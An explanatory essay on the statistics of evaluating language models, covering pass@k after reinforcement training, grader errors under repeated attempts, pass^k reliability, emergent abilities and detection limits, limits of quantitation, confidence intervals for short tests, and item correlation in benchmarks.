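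A limit on answer length can also create or hide a crossover. With a limit of 8,000 tokens (short pieces of text), one base model ran out of space in 30.6% of attempts, compared with 12.2% for its trained version, and the grader marked unfinished answers wrong. The base model never overtook the trained one at that limit, but it did at 32,000 tokens.

Yang then tested four trained models with the higher limit on 1,060 problems that were not in one of the main training sets:

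| Trained model | Lead over base model, 1 attempt | Lead over base model, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points |

Only the first two crossovers met the criterion. The losses came from 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model had solved. On these, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. In one example, the base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one 105 times and the other never. Fourteen successes are far more than uniform guessing would produce, so the model had lost a real ability to solve the second problem. Luck is harder to rule out for problems that the base model solved only once.

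Small benchmarks can't show whether repeated attempts find ability or accumulate luck. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that on AIME 2026 a base model scored 36.7% at k = 32, while its three trained versions scored 36.7%, 30.0% and 26.7%. The benchmark has 30 problems, so the base model solved 11 and the trained versions solved 11, nine and eight.

A model may also gain new abilities while its pass@k falls. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed a model through 20 passes over its training problems. Between the fifth and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, but a larger number became unsolvable.

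Individual changes of this kind are weak evidence. A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 1.2%, and a problem with a constant 0.1% success rate would seem newly solvable in 23% of later sets of 256 attempts. The same team's experiment is more convincing, because pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks when they trained only on problems with no successes in the current attempts.

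In theory, too, the result depends on the model and the training. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, treats a model as a mixture of problem-solving strategies and training as a shift towards the more successful ones. Liu proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve some of the problems, any gain in pass@1 must make some problem harder for the model. If the loss falls on the hardest problems, the base model must overtake the trained model at large k. But if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, training can improve pass@1 without making any problem harder.

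Adding outside information can also help. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gave models a teacher's guidance on problems near or beyond their limits, and raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for several base models. Yue and colleagues had earlier found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions stayed ahead of its base model at every k they tested.

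Together, the studies give good evidence that this training can make some problems unsolvable in practice. They don't support a general rule that it can't add abilities. A comparison at large k is most useful when it reports the number of successes on each item, because readers can then see how many of the disputed items had only one or two correct answers.

### Grader errors when a model keeps trying

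Repeated attempts also give a faulty grader more chances to pass wrong work. This matters outside benchmarks when a system keeps generating programs until one passes the available tests. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this method in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (first titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*), using HumanEval and a similar benchmark, MBPP. They used each benchmark's original tests as the grader, then checked whether the passing programs were correct with a much larger set of tests. Programs that passed the original tests were more often wrong when they came from weaker models.

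This limits what repetition can achieve. If only 80% of a weak model's passing programs are correct, it can't be right more than 80% of the time, however many attempts it makes. A stronger model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt will always be better. Some of the models tested could never match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

The share of wrong programs also rose with the number of attempts, because models solve easy tasks early and keep trying on hard ones. Imagine 50 tasks on which a model succeeds half the time and 50 on which it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, with a grader that wrongly passes 1% of failures. The model stops at the first pass:

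| Attempts allowed per task | Tasks passed | Wrong passes | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.8 | 0.7 | 3% |
| 4 | 49.2 | 2.4 | 5% |
| 100 | 83.4 | 30.9 | 37% |

If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit in this example is four attempts. With the same ratio, Stroebl and colleagues found a best limit of five or fewer for all four models they plotted. At higher ratios, the best limit was sometimes zero.

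The models they tested are now old, but later work supports the main finding. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found the same link between a model's accuracy and its rate of wrong passes on extended versions of both benchmarks and on CodeContests, a set of competition problems. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows that weaker models have a larger share of wrong passes even if the grader is equally lenient to every model, because they produce fewer correct solutions.

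None of this applies to a perfect grader, such as a program that checks formal proofs. Wrong rejections matter less when a model can try again, because a later correct attempt may pass.

### What pass^k answers

People who use an agent for customer service need it to handle every similar request correctly, and a single success in ten attempts is little use to them. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k for this purpose. If c of n attempts at a task succeed, the share of choices of k attempts that contain only successes is

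pass^k for one task = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

With three successes in four attempts, three of the six possible pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 50%.

Models with the same average can differ greatly on pass^k. On *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of auditing tasks, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both succeeded in 29% of single attempts, but GLM-5.2 passed 16% of tasks on all eight attempts (pass^8) and Kimi K3 passed almost none. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 69% of single attempts and passed 44% of tasks on all eight. If it had the same 69% chance on every task, its pass^8 would be 5%, so it must be very reliable on some tasks and much less reliable on others.

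The gap between pass@k and pass^k can be even wider. On the 507 business tasks in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), Kimi K3 solved 93.9% at least once in 20 attempts, the highest share of any model tested, but its pass^20 was 17.6%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts but second on pass^20, with 46.9%.

Those pass^20 figures are somewhat too high because the benchmark raises each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power. A task with 19 successes in 20 attempts counts as 36% of a pass, but it would count as zero under the unbiased formula.

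A low pass^k is poor evidence that an ability is absent, since a model that succeeds 80% of the time on every task has a pass^20 of about 1%. A high pass^k also doesn't rule out a fixed floor, because a do-nothing agent's score stays the same as k rises. A real agent's score usually falls, so it can beat the do-nothing agent on single attempts and still score below it on pass^k.

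## Whether scores of zero and sudden gains reflect the detection limit

On some benchmarks, small models score zero and larger ones suddenly do well. The same scores can result whether the ability appeared suddenly or grew for a long time at success rates below the limit of detection (LoD). The difference matters because steady growth gives developers a chance to see a new ability coming, if they measure finely enough.

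### How small gains add up over many steps

Suppose a task has L steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake means it fails the task. If mistakes are independent, the model completes the task with probability pᴸ. The table shows the expected results on 100 ten-step tasks that no blank can pass.

| Success rate per step | Success rate per task | Expected passes | Chance of scoring zero |
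|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.1 | 91% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 0.6 | 55% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 2.8 | 6% |
| 80% | 10.7% | 10.7 | 0.001% |
| 90% | 34.9% | 34.9 | Almost 0% |

The limit of blank (LoB) here is zero passes, and the limit of detection (LoD) is a success rate of about 3%. A model reaches the LoD when it gets 70.3% of the steps right. Below that, even large improvements may not show up in the score. Going from 30% to 50% per step makes success on the whole task about 165 times as likely, but a model at either level will probably score zero. Going from 70% to 90%, also a 20-point gain, raises the expected score from 3% to 35%.

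Longer tasks make the effect stronger. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the formula for the number of steps a model can complete with success rate s, which is ln s / ln p, where p is the accuracy per step. At a 50% success rate, this is 69 steps when accuracy per step is 99% and 693 steps when it is 99.9%. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a popular measure of progress, the length of task that a model completes half the time. That length can grow exponentially while the error rate per step merely shrinks towards zero.

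In practice, a model's mistakes are not independent. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then asked them to keep a running total as words arrived. Qwen3-32B almost always got the first step right, but by turn 15 fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes. Seeing their own earlier mistakes made models more likely to make new ones, except for models that reasoned before answering. When accuracy falls during a task, a calculation based on the first step overestimates the chance of finishing without a mistake.

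It can also underestimate the completion rate. A model that gets every step right on half the tasks and every step wrong on the others averages 50% per step and completes 50% of the tasks, rather than the estimated 0.1%.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a task with only one step can also show a jump if the grader applies a threshold to something that improves smoothly. Suppose the quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve. If the average rises from three standard deviations below the pass mark to two, the pass rate rises from 0.1% to 2.3%. If the average then rises another two standard deviations, the pass rate reaches 50%.

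### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined emergent abilities as those "not present in smaller models" but present in larger ones. They inferred absence from scores near the floor, so "not present" meant roughly what a laboratory would call "not detected". On a test of simple arithmetic, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion.

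In the same paper, Wei and colleagues recognised that exact-match grading could hide gradual progress. On six tasks, smaller models were assigning higher probabilities to the correct answers while their scores stayed near the floor. But the researchers thought the lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation for the jumps, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where a model doesn't have to get a long answer exactly right.

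Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the choice of metric and from test sets that were too small. They asked GPT-3 models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. With exact-match grading, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped at the largest model size. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to get the correct answer, performance improved steadily with model size.

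Changing the metric also changes what is measured, so their next experiment, which kept exact-match grading, is better evidence. They generated more test items, and every model in the family scored above chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as pᴸ predicts. At least on these tasks, the smaller models had some ability that the original tests had too few items to detect.

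Schaeffer and colleagues describe a test's resolution as one divided by the number of items, which is the smallest amount by which the score can change. But by the rule of three, reliably detecting a success rate that low requires about three times as many items.

They also found that two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which is based on the probabilities a model gives to the options. If a model raises the probability of the right option from 10% to 30% but still gives a wrong option a higher probability, its Brier score can improve while its accuracy doesn't. The LaMDA result is weaker evidence than the arithmetic result because it doesn't show that the smaller models' accuracy was above the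 floor.

The two biggest available GPT-3 models also differed greatly in size, with 175 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, so even a gradual rise in scores between them would look like a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that some reported jumps were products of the analysis, but they did not rule out real ones.

### Sampling until a success

More attempts can lower the LoD without more items. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, proposed a method called PassUntil:

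1. Generate an answer and grade it immediately.
2. Repeat until the model has succeeded r times, where r is usually 1 or 2.
3. Divide r by the number of attempts, K, to estimate the success rate.

At a success rate of p, it takes r/p attempts on average to get r successes. If the rate is one in 100,000, the first success takes about 100,000 attempts and the second comes after about 200,000. The team stopped after 10,000 attempts at each problem in HumanEval, the programming benchmark, and after 100,000 at each item in its other tests. With a cap of 100,000 attempts, the LoD for a single item is a success rate of about 0.003%.

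Hu and colleagues used the method to predict the score of a model with 2.4 billion parameters from six smaller ones. They fitted the results for individual problems with the curve exp(−cN⁻ᵅ), where N is the number of parameters and c and α are constants. For the hardest problems, they also used the probabilities that models gave to the correct answers. The prediction for HumanEval was 5.987%, and the actual score was 5.990%.

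The close agreement was partly luck. A simpler fit to the average score predicted 6.55%. In a second series of models, the prediction for a task of identifying films from emoji was 0.31%, about a fifth higher than the actual 0.26%. The predicted model was also only 1.6 times as large as the biggest one used for the fit. On an ordinary test of the emoji task, with one attempt at each of the 41 items, a model with an average success rate of 0.26% would still score zero about 90% of the time.

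The estimate r/K is also too high on average. If the true rate is 1%, stopping at the first success gives an average estimate of 4.7%, and stopping at the second gives 1.9%. Testers can remove this bias by waiting for at least two successes and using (r − 1)/(K − 1) instead.

Lucky answers are a more serious problem. In 100,000 attempts, a guess with a one-in-10,000 chance of being right succeeds about ten times. The grader for the emoji task accepted any output that contained the film's name, so a model could pass by writing a common word such as "it". Hu and colleagues removed these items because large and small models had similar success rates on them, which suggested luck. A blank run without the emoji would be a more direct check.

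For the same reason, the method works only when the floor is practically zero. On four-option items, a random guesser soon succeeds, so the tester has to look for a small rise above 25%. Reliably detecting a rise of one percentage point takes about 20,500 independent attempts, whereas 299 are enough to detect a 1% success rate when the floor is zero.

PassUntil did not make every ability predictable. On five of eight tasks with unusual patterns, such as rewriting dates in an invented format, success rates rose smoothly but faster than the fitted curve. Hu and colleagues proved that if each step of a task follows the curve, multiplying the steps' success rates can't cause this acceleration. On the other three tasks, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts.

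### Forecasts from fewer attempts

Testers can rarely make so many attempts, so researchers have tried to forecast rare successes from small samples. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) fit a flexible curve to how success rates vary between problems, and use more of the attempts on the hardest ones. Their forecasts matched results from 10,000 attempts per problem more closely than those of earlier methods. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predicted rare undesirable outputs in much larger samples than they had tested, usually to within a factor of ten.

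Such forecasts depend on the assumed curve. After 16 attempts, a problem that a model solves once in 1,000 attempts looks almost the same as one it can never solve, because the model will fail all 16 attempts at the first problem 98% of the time. After 1,000 attempts, it will probably have solved the first problem. In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) prove that adding more problems with the same number of attempts each does not generally remove this ambiguity. In one of their examples, results from 16 attempts per problem were compatible with failure rates at 1,000 attempts that differed by a factor of more than 2,600.

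Some scores of zero persist even in very large samples. In the data that Singh and Singh analysed, Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed 87 of 140 competition programming problems on all 10,000 attempts. For any one of these problems, the result rules out a success rate much above 0.03%, but it doesn't show whether the model would solve the problem more rarely than that or never.

### Jumps that remain under finer measurement

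Some changes stay sharp even when researchers measure probabilities directly. The best evidence comes from small models that researchers can train many times. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models differed in size and random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. At many sizes, the results split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. The share of successful models rose gradually with size.

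The split remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure of error, so the grading threshold did not create it. This suggests a third explanation for sudden gains, in which each model either learns the skill or doesn't, but no fixed size is required beyond a fairly low minimum. A researcher who trains one model of each size may see a jump because one run failed and the next succeeded.

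Their experiment with MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, supports a narrower conclusion. They reset the last layers of a small Qwen model 80 times and retrained it each time on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. With one mixture, some runs scored near 0% and others at least 25%. The low-scoring runs had failed to learn the answer format, and guessing alone would score about 25%. The jump therefore mostly reflects whether the model learned to give readable answers rather than how much it knew.

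In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters through training. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct next token stayed very small and then jumped between two saved versions of the model. The timing of the jump differed between seeds, and some of the smaller models never learned the skill.

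Sampling error can't explain these jumps, because the researchers read the probabilities directly from the model. But a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand would look flat on a graph with a linear scale. The logarithm of the probability is a better test. In the team's experiments with artificial data, a loss based on this logarithm still showed long plateaus followed by sharp drops.

The team also looked for the cause in the model's attention heads, the parts that control which earlier tokens it uses. When they copied the patterns of up to 16 heads from just after a jump into the version saved just before it, the earlier version could do most of the task. The model already had most of the abilities it needed, but could not apply them until it learned which tokens to use. A test of the finished skill would have shown little sign of this jump beforehand, however many attempts it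 included.

### Partial credit and all-or-nothing success

Partial credit can greatly lower the LoD. On a test of 100 sums with ten-digit answers, a blank that fills in random digits gets about 100 of the 1,000 digits right, and the LoB is 116 digits. If all digits are equally hard and independent, a model reaches the LoD when it gets about 13.4% of digits right, compared with 70.3% under exact match. At 13.4%, it would get a whole answer right about twice in a billion attempts.

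The lower limit applies to a different ability, though, because a model that can't add may still estimate the first digit of a sum. Partial credit can also raise the score an agent gets for doing nothing. In *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026), one software task gives 20% of the credit for preserving the data while fixing a slow database query. An agent that does nothing also preserves the data, so it might get that 20%. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) reports that agents passed about 52% to 65% of the sub-criteria on tasks they failed, depending on the agent. Readers would need a do-nothing agent's score on those tasks to know how much of this is progress.

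Many benchmark designers prefer all-or-nothing grading because users need a finished result. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion, since the designers consider all of them essential. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, is "strict on purpose" but also gives a separate score for partial progress. Hu and colleagues raised a related objection, that switching to a smooth metric doesn't explain the sudden rise in the score people care about.

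That is a good reason to keep the strict score, but it doesn't make a zero more informative. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), which tests web agents, calls complete success "too coarse" for its difficult tasks and adds three measures of partial success. Using both kinds of score is better, because the strict score shows whether the agent is useful now and the partial score can show progress towards that point.

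### Measurements that separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about finer measurements:

| Measurement | Gradual growth below the LoD | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per step as models grow | Rises steadily | Stays near the floor, then jumps |
| Success rate per task, with thousands of attempts | Rises steadily from a small value | Stays near zero, then jumps |
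| Log probability of the correct answer | Rises steadily | Stays flat, then jumps |
| Several training runs at one size | Similar results | Results may split into two groups |

The first two measurements are most useful together. If a model gets 50% of steps right on ten-step tasks, gradual growth predicts a success rate of about 0.1%, so a zero on 100 tasks is expected and provides almost no evidence of a sudden change. If the model also fails about 3,070 different tasks of the same kind, the prediction is probably wrong. At 90% per step, a zero on 100 tasks would be enough to reject the prediction. If the prediction is wrong, the model might be unable to combine the steps, or the grader or harness might be faulty.

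Testers should measure each step as part of the whole task, because models may do worse after their own mistakes. They should also follow several training runs where they can afford to. They usually can't for the largest models, so the evidence for sudden changes comes mainly from much smaller ones.

For a dangerous ability, the success rate per step can also show how close a model is to the LoD. A model that gets 20% of steps right and one that gets 60% right could both score zero on 100 ten-step tasks. If both per-step rates rose by 20 percentage points, the first model would succeed about once in 10,000 attempts, and the second about once in nine.

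## How many items a score needs before its size can be trusted

Detecting an ability takes far fewer items than measuring it. On the test of 198 four-option items, the limit of detection (LoD) is a true success rate of 36.1%, or about 15% after correction for guessing. A model at that level would usually get a corrected score between 6% and 24%. A reader could tell that the model does better than guessing, but not by how much. The limit of quantitation (LoQ) is the lowest level at which the size of a score is also precise enough to use, so it depends on the accuracy goal. The calculations below use two common laboratory goals, coefficients of variation (CVs) of 20% and 10%.

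### A formula for the limit of quantitation

Suppose a model has a true success rate s on a test of N independent items with guessing rate g. Its raw score has a standard deviation (SD) of √(s(1 − s)/N). The corrected score averages (s − g)/(1 − g), and its SD is the raw SD divided by 1 − g. The factor 1 − g cancels when one is divided by the other:

CV = √(s(1 − s)/N) / (s − g)

Setting the CV to a goal v and squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in s. With A = N × v², its solution is

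LoQ = [1 + 2Ag + √(1 + 4Ag(1 − g))] / [2(1 + A)]

If guessing is impossible, g is 0 and the formula becomes 1/(1 + A). For 198 four-option items and a goal of 20%, A is 7.92 and the LoQ is a raw score of 42.6%, or 85 correct answers. For a goal of 10%, the LoQ is 59.8%, or 119 correct answers.

| Items | Four options, CV 20% | Four options, CV 10% | No guessing, CV 20% | No guessing, CV 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
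| 30 | 67.7% | 86.8% | 45.5% | 76.9% |
| 100 | 50.0% | 70.6% | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| 198 | 42.6% | 59.8% | 11.2% | 33.6% |
| 1,000 | 32.4% | 40.5% | 2.4% | 9.1% |

A goal of 20% is fairly loose. At the LoQ of 42.6%, the corrected score averages 23.4%, but 95% of runs would fall between about 14% and 33%. A reader can conclude from such a score that a model knows roughly a quarter of the answers, but not that it knows more than a model with a corrected score of 20%.

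A test needs more items when test-takers can guess the answers. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper about testing people who work with AI, proves that a test with a guessing floor of g needs (1 + g)/(1 − g) times as many items as a test without guessing to be equally precise for a test-taker whose ability matches the items' difficulty. That is 1.67 times as many with four options and three times as many with two. The CV formula gives the same ratio for a model that knows half the answers. For a model that knows only a tenth of them, a four-option test needs 4.3 times as many items as a free-text test, so removing the options helps most with weak models.

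### More attempts or more items

The formula assumes one attempt per item and a random sample of items from a much larger population. Whether the second assumption is right depends on what the score is meant to describe. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, released in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's success rate on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, its success rate on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

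The two quantities have different sources of error. Let B be the variance of a model's success rate between items, and let W be the average variance of a single attempt at one item. With K attempts at each of N items, the score has a variance of

B/N + W/(N × K)

as an estimate of generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, only the second term counts, because the items are fixed. More attempts shrink the second term towards zero but leave the first unchanged.

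Data from Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, show how much this matters. Cacioli ran several small models ten times on each of 2,000 items from MMLU-Pro, the broad knowledge test. Llama 3, with eight billion parameters, had an accuracy of 37.0%, and differences between items accounted for about 78% of the variance in its results. On a test made of such items, the SDs in percentage points would be:

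| Test | SD for benchmark accuracy | SD for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 198 items, one attempt each | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| 198 items, ten attempts each | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| 1,980 items, one attempt each | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The last two tests use the same number of attempts. Rerunning the 198 items barely improves the estimate of generalized accuracy, and even a million attempts per item would leave an SD of 3.0 points. Reruns are a good way to measure benchmark accuracy, which is the right measure for checking whether a software update made a model worse on a fixed list of tasks. But most claims about ability concern generalized accuracy, and a better estimate of that requires more items.

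Reruns help more when a model answers the same question inconsistently. NIST compared two reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. The models' accuracy varied more from question to question on word problems about small tables than on judging whether arguments were valid, but their answers to each table question were more consistent across attempts. Extra attempts would therefore reduce the error more on the argument task.

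NIST also demonstrates a regression model that estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability together. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, the regression gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data, some of which evaluators can check.

Adding attempts or items will not remove an error that a grader makes on every item. *Ask Which, Not How Good* estimates that on three of four benchmarks with AI graders, two graders with 30 items gave more reliable results than one grader could with any number of items. On the fourth, AlpacaEval 2, one grader needed 153 items to match two graders with 30.

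### Items that share a source

Many benchmarks contain groups of related items, such as several questions about one passage or several bugs from one software project. If a model tends to get all the items in a group right or all of them wrong, each extra item in the group adds little information. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of items per source and ρ is the correlation between results on items from the same source. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally precise.

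Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the loss on GSM-Symbolic, which contains many variants of each of its school mathematics problems. A small Qwen model took repeated tests of 100 problems drawn from different numbers of templates:

| Templates | Problems per template | SD of the score | Ordinary 95% intervals that contained the true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
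| 50 | 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 | 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

The correlation was about 0.74, so the design effect for ten templates is 7.7, and the 100 problems are worth about 13 independent ones. The formula predicts that the ten-template test's SD will be 2.8 times that of the 100-template test, but the actual ratio was about 3.5. Most of the difference arose because the 100-template test used a large share of a limited pool of templates, so its scores varied unusually little. When Qiu allowed for this, the prediction was almost exact.

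Bugs from the same software project are much less alike than items from the same template. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 real software bugs, the median correlation within a project was 0.034. Even so, a test of 40 bugs from two projects was only as precise as a test of about 26 bugs chosen at random. A test of 40 bugs spread over eight projects was slightly more precise than one of 40 chosen at random.

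Related items also raise the LoQ. Suppose the 198 four-option items come from 66 passages with three questions each, and the correlation between answers on the same passage is 0.2. The design effect is 1.4, so the test is as precise as one with about 141 independent items. For a CV goal of 20%, its LoQ rises from 42.6% to 46.0%.

A test with very few sources can't show how much its sources differ. Qiu tried the standard remedy of resampling whole sources from the test results. The 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, and never with a single software project. Using the correlation from other data worked much better. Results from ten earlier systems on SWE-bench Verified were usually enough to plan the test of a new system, although the correlation varied between systems.

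### Intervals for short tests

The LoQ formula uses a model's true success rate, which nobody knows. In practice, evaluators put the observed score, ŝ, into the same expression for the SD and report

ŝ ± 1.96 × √(ŝ(1 − ŝ)/N)

as a 95% interval. This relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which states that averages of many independent results approximately follow a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the approximation is too poor for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

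One simulation study covered tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. For each of 100 true success rates, drawn evenly between 0 and 1, it generated 200 sets of results at each length and counted how often 95% intervals contained the true rate. Even with 100 items, the usual interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed results thousands of times, also contained the true rate less than 95% of the time on small tests.

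Two other methods came close to 95% at every length. The Wilson interval contains every true rate within 1.96 SDs of the observed score, using the SD calculated from that true rate instead of from the score. The Bayesian interval starts by treating all rates as equally plausible. After k successes in N attempts, it takes the middle 95% of a beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + N − k. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either one and consider the Clopper–Pearson interval too wide.

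The choice matters for a low score. If a model passes two of 30 items, the 95% intervals are:

| Method | Interval |
|---|---|
| Usual formula | −2.3% to 15.6% |
| Bootstrap | 0% to 16.7% |
| Wilson | 1.8% to 21.3% |
| Bayesian | 2.0% to 21.4% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.8% to 22.1% |

The usual formula gives an interval that includes negative success rates, which are impossible. More seriously, the interval's upper end is too low. It excludes a true rate of 18%, although a model with that rate would pass two or fewer items about 7% of the time. For a dangerous ability, this error would make a model look safer than the evidence supports. With no passes at all, the usual formula gives an interval from 0 to 0, while the Wilson interval extends to 11.4%.

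The problem shrinks as the numbers of successes and failures both grow. At 99 correct answers out of 198, the usual interval is ±7.0 points and the Wilson interval is ±6.9. But a long test isn't enough by itself. With ten passes in 1,000 attempts, the usual interval is 0.4% to 1.6%, and the Wilson interval is 0.5% to 1.8%.

All of these intervals assume that items are independent. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions in groups, even the usual formula adjusted for groups did poorly on small tests. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave the right coverage at every test size.

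### The precision profile

Laboratories usually find an LoQ from a precision profile, a graph of CV against concentration. *The Roche Total Mycophenolic Acid® assay* describes a typical case, a test for a drug that suppresses the immune system. The laboratory measured five low-level samples on each of 20 days, fitted a curve to the CVs and set the LoQ at the concentration where the curve reached 20%. The CV limit varies between tests. *Application of the latest CLSI EP guidelines in light-initiated chemiluminescent assay* used 6.98% for a testosterone test.

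If a benchmark's items are independent, we can calculate its profile from the CV formula without collecting samples. The table gives the profile of the 198-item test, including the CV of the failure rate. This CV matters more for strong models, because a model that fails 2% of the time fails half as often as one that fails 4% of the time, although their scores are almost the same.

| True success rate | Corrected score | CV of corrected score | CV of failure rate |
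|---|---|---|---|
| 30.0% | 6.7% | 65% | 5% |
| 36.1% (the LoD) | 14.8% | 31% | 5% |
| 42.6% | 23.4% | 20% | 6% |
| 59.8% | 46.5% | 10% | 9% |
| 80.0% | 73.3% | 5% | 14% |
| 88.8% | 85.1% | 4% | 20% |
| 95.0% | 93.3% | 2% | 31% |

The test therefore measures both successes and failures with a CV of 20% or less only when the true success rate is between 42.6% and 88.8%. For a CV of 10%, the range narrows to 59.8% to 66.4%. A 30-item test can't reach a CV of 20% for both at any success rate, because it measures successes that precisely only above 67.7% and failures only below 54.5%.

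The profile can also show how precisely a score measures a model's general ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models and benchmarks on one scale by assuming that scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve. The curve is steep in the middle and almost flat near 0% and 100%, where models of quite different ability get similar scores. The uncertainty in ability is the noise in the score divided by the slope of the curve.

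In a simple model of this kind, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, determines an AI system's ability to within 0.75 index points, while a score of 95% determines it only to within 4 points. The slope of the curve relating score to ability is proportional to s(1 − s), where s is the score. This product is 0.25 at a score of 50% and 0.0475 at 95%, so at 95% the curve is 5.3 times flatter and the uncertainty in ability is 5.3 times larger.

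The second figure is rough because the model assumes equal noise at every score, while real scores vary less near 0% and 100%. If all the noise came from sampling items, the uncertainty at a score of 95% would be about 1.7 points instead of 4. Ability would still be harder to measure at that score than near 50%.

A designer can widen a benchmark's useful range by mixing easy and hard items, but then fewer items suit any one model. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) found a poor match between items and models on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. Engineering questions were the most informative about the strongest models but made up only 4% of the benchmark. The analysis covered only 29 models, so the result for a single subject is uncertain.

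Items that are too easy or too hard can make up most of a test. When Cacioli compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, 52.4% of the 2,000 items were always wrong or always right for both versions in ten attempts each. For Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, the share was 67.4%. Such items help establish a model's overall score but can't show which version is better. The models had only seven or eight billion parameters, and the shares would differ for stronger models.

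### Gaps between models

Readers often use scores to compare models. When two models attempt the same items, only the items that one passes and the other fails affect the gap between them. If these make up a share d of the items, the smallest gap that a test of N independent items can reliably detect is approximately

2.80 × √(d/N)

The number 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false positives to 5%, and 0.84, which limits false negatives to 20%. The resulting threshold is like an LoD for a difference, but it allows more false negatives. If two models disagree on 20% of the items, a 198-item test can reliably detect a gap of 8.9 points. Detecting a gap of one point would take about 15,700 items.

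Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applied this standard to two public leaderboards of older, openly available models. A gap counted as resolved if the benchmark had enough items to detect a gap of that size reliably. Among 40 comparisons of models with seven or eight billion parameters, the results were:

| Gap between the models | Comparisons | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
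| Up to 2 points | 7 | 7 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 |
| More than 5 points | 23 | 0 |

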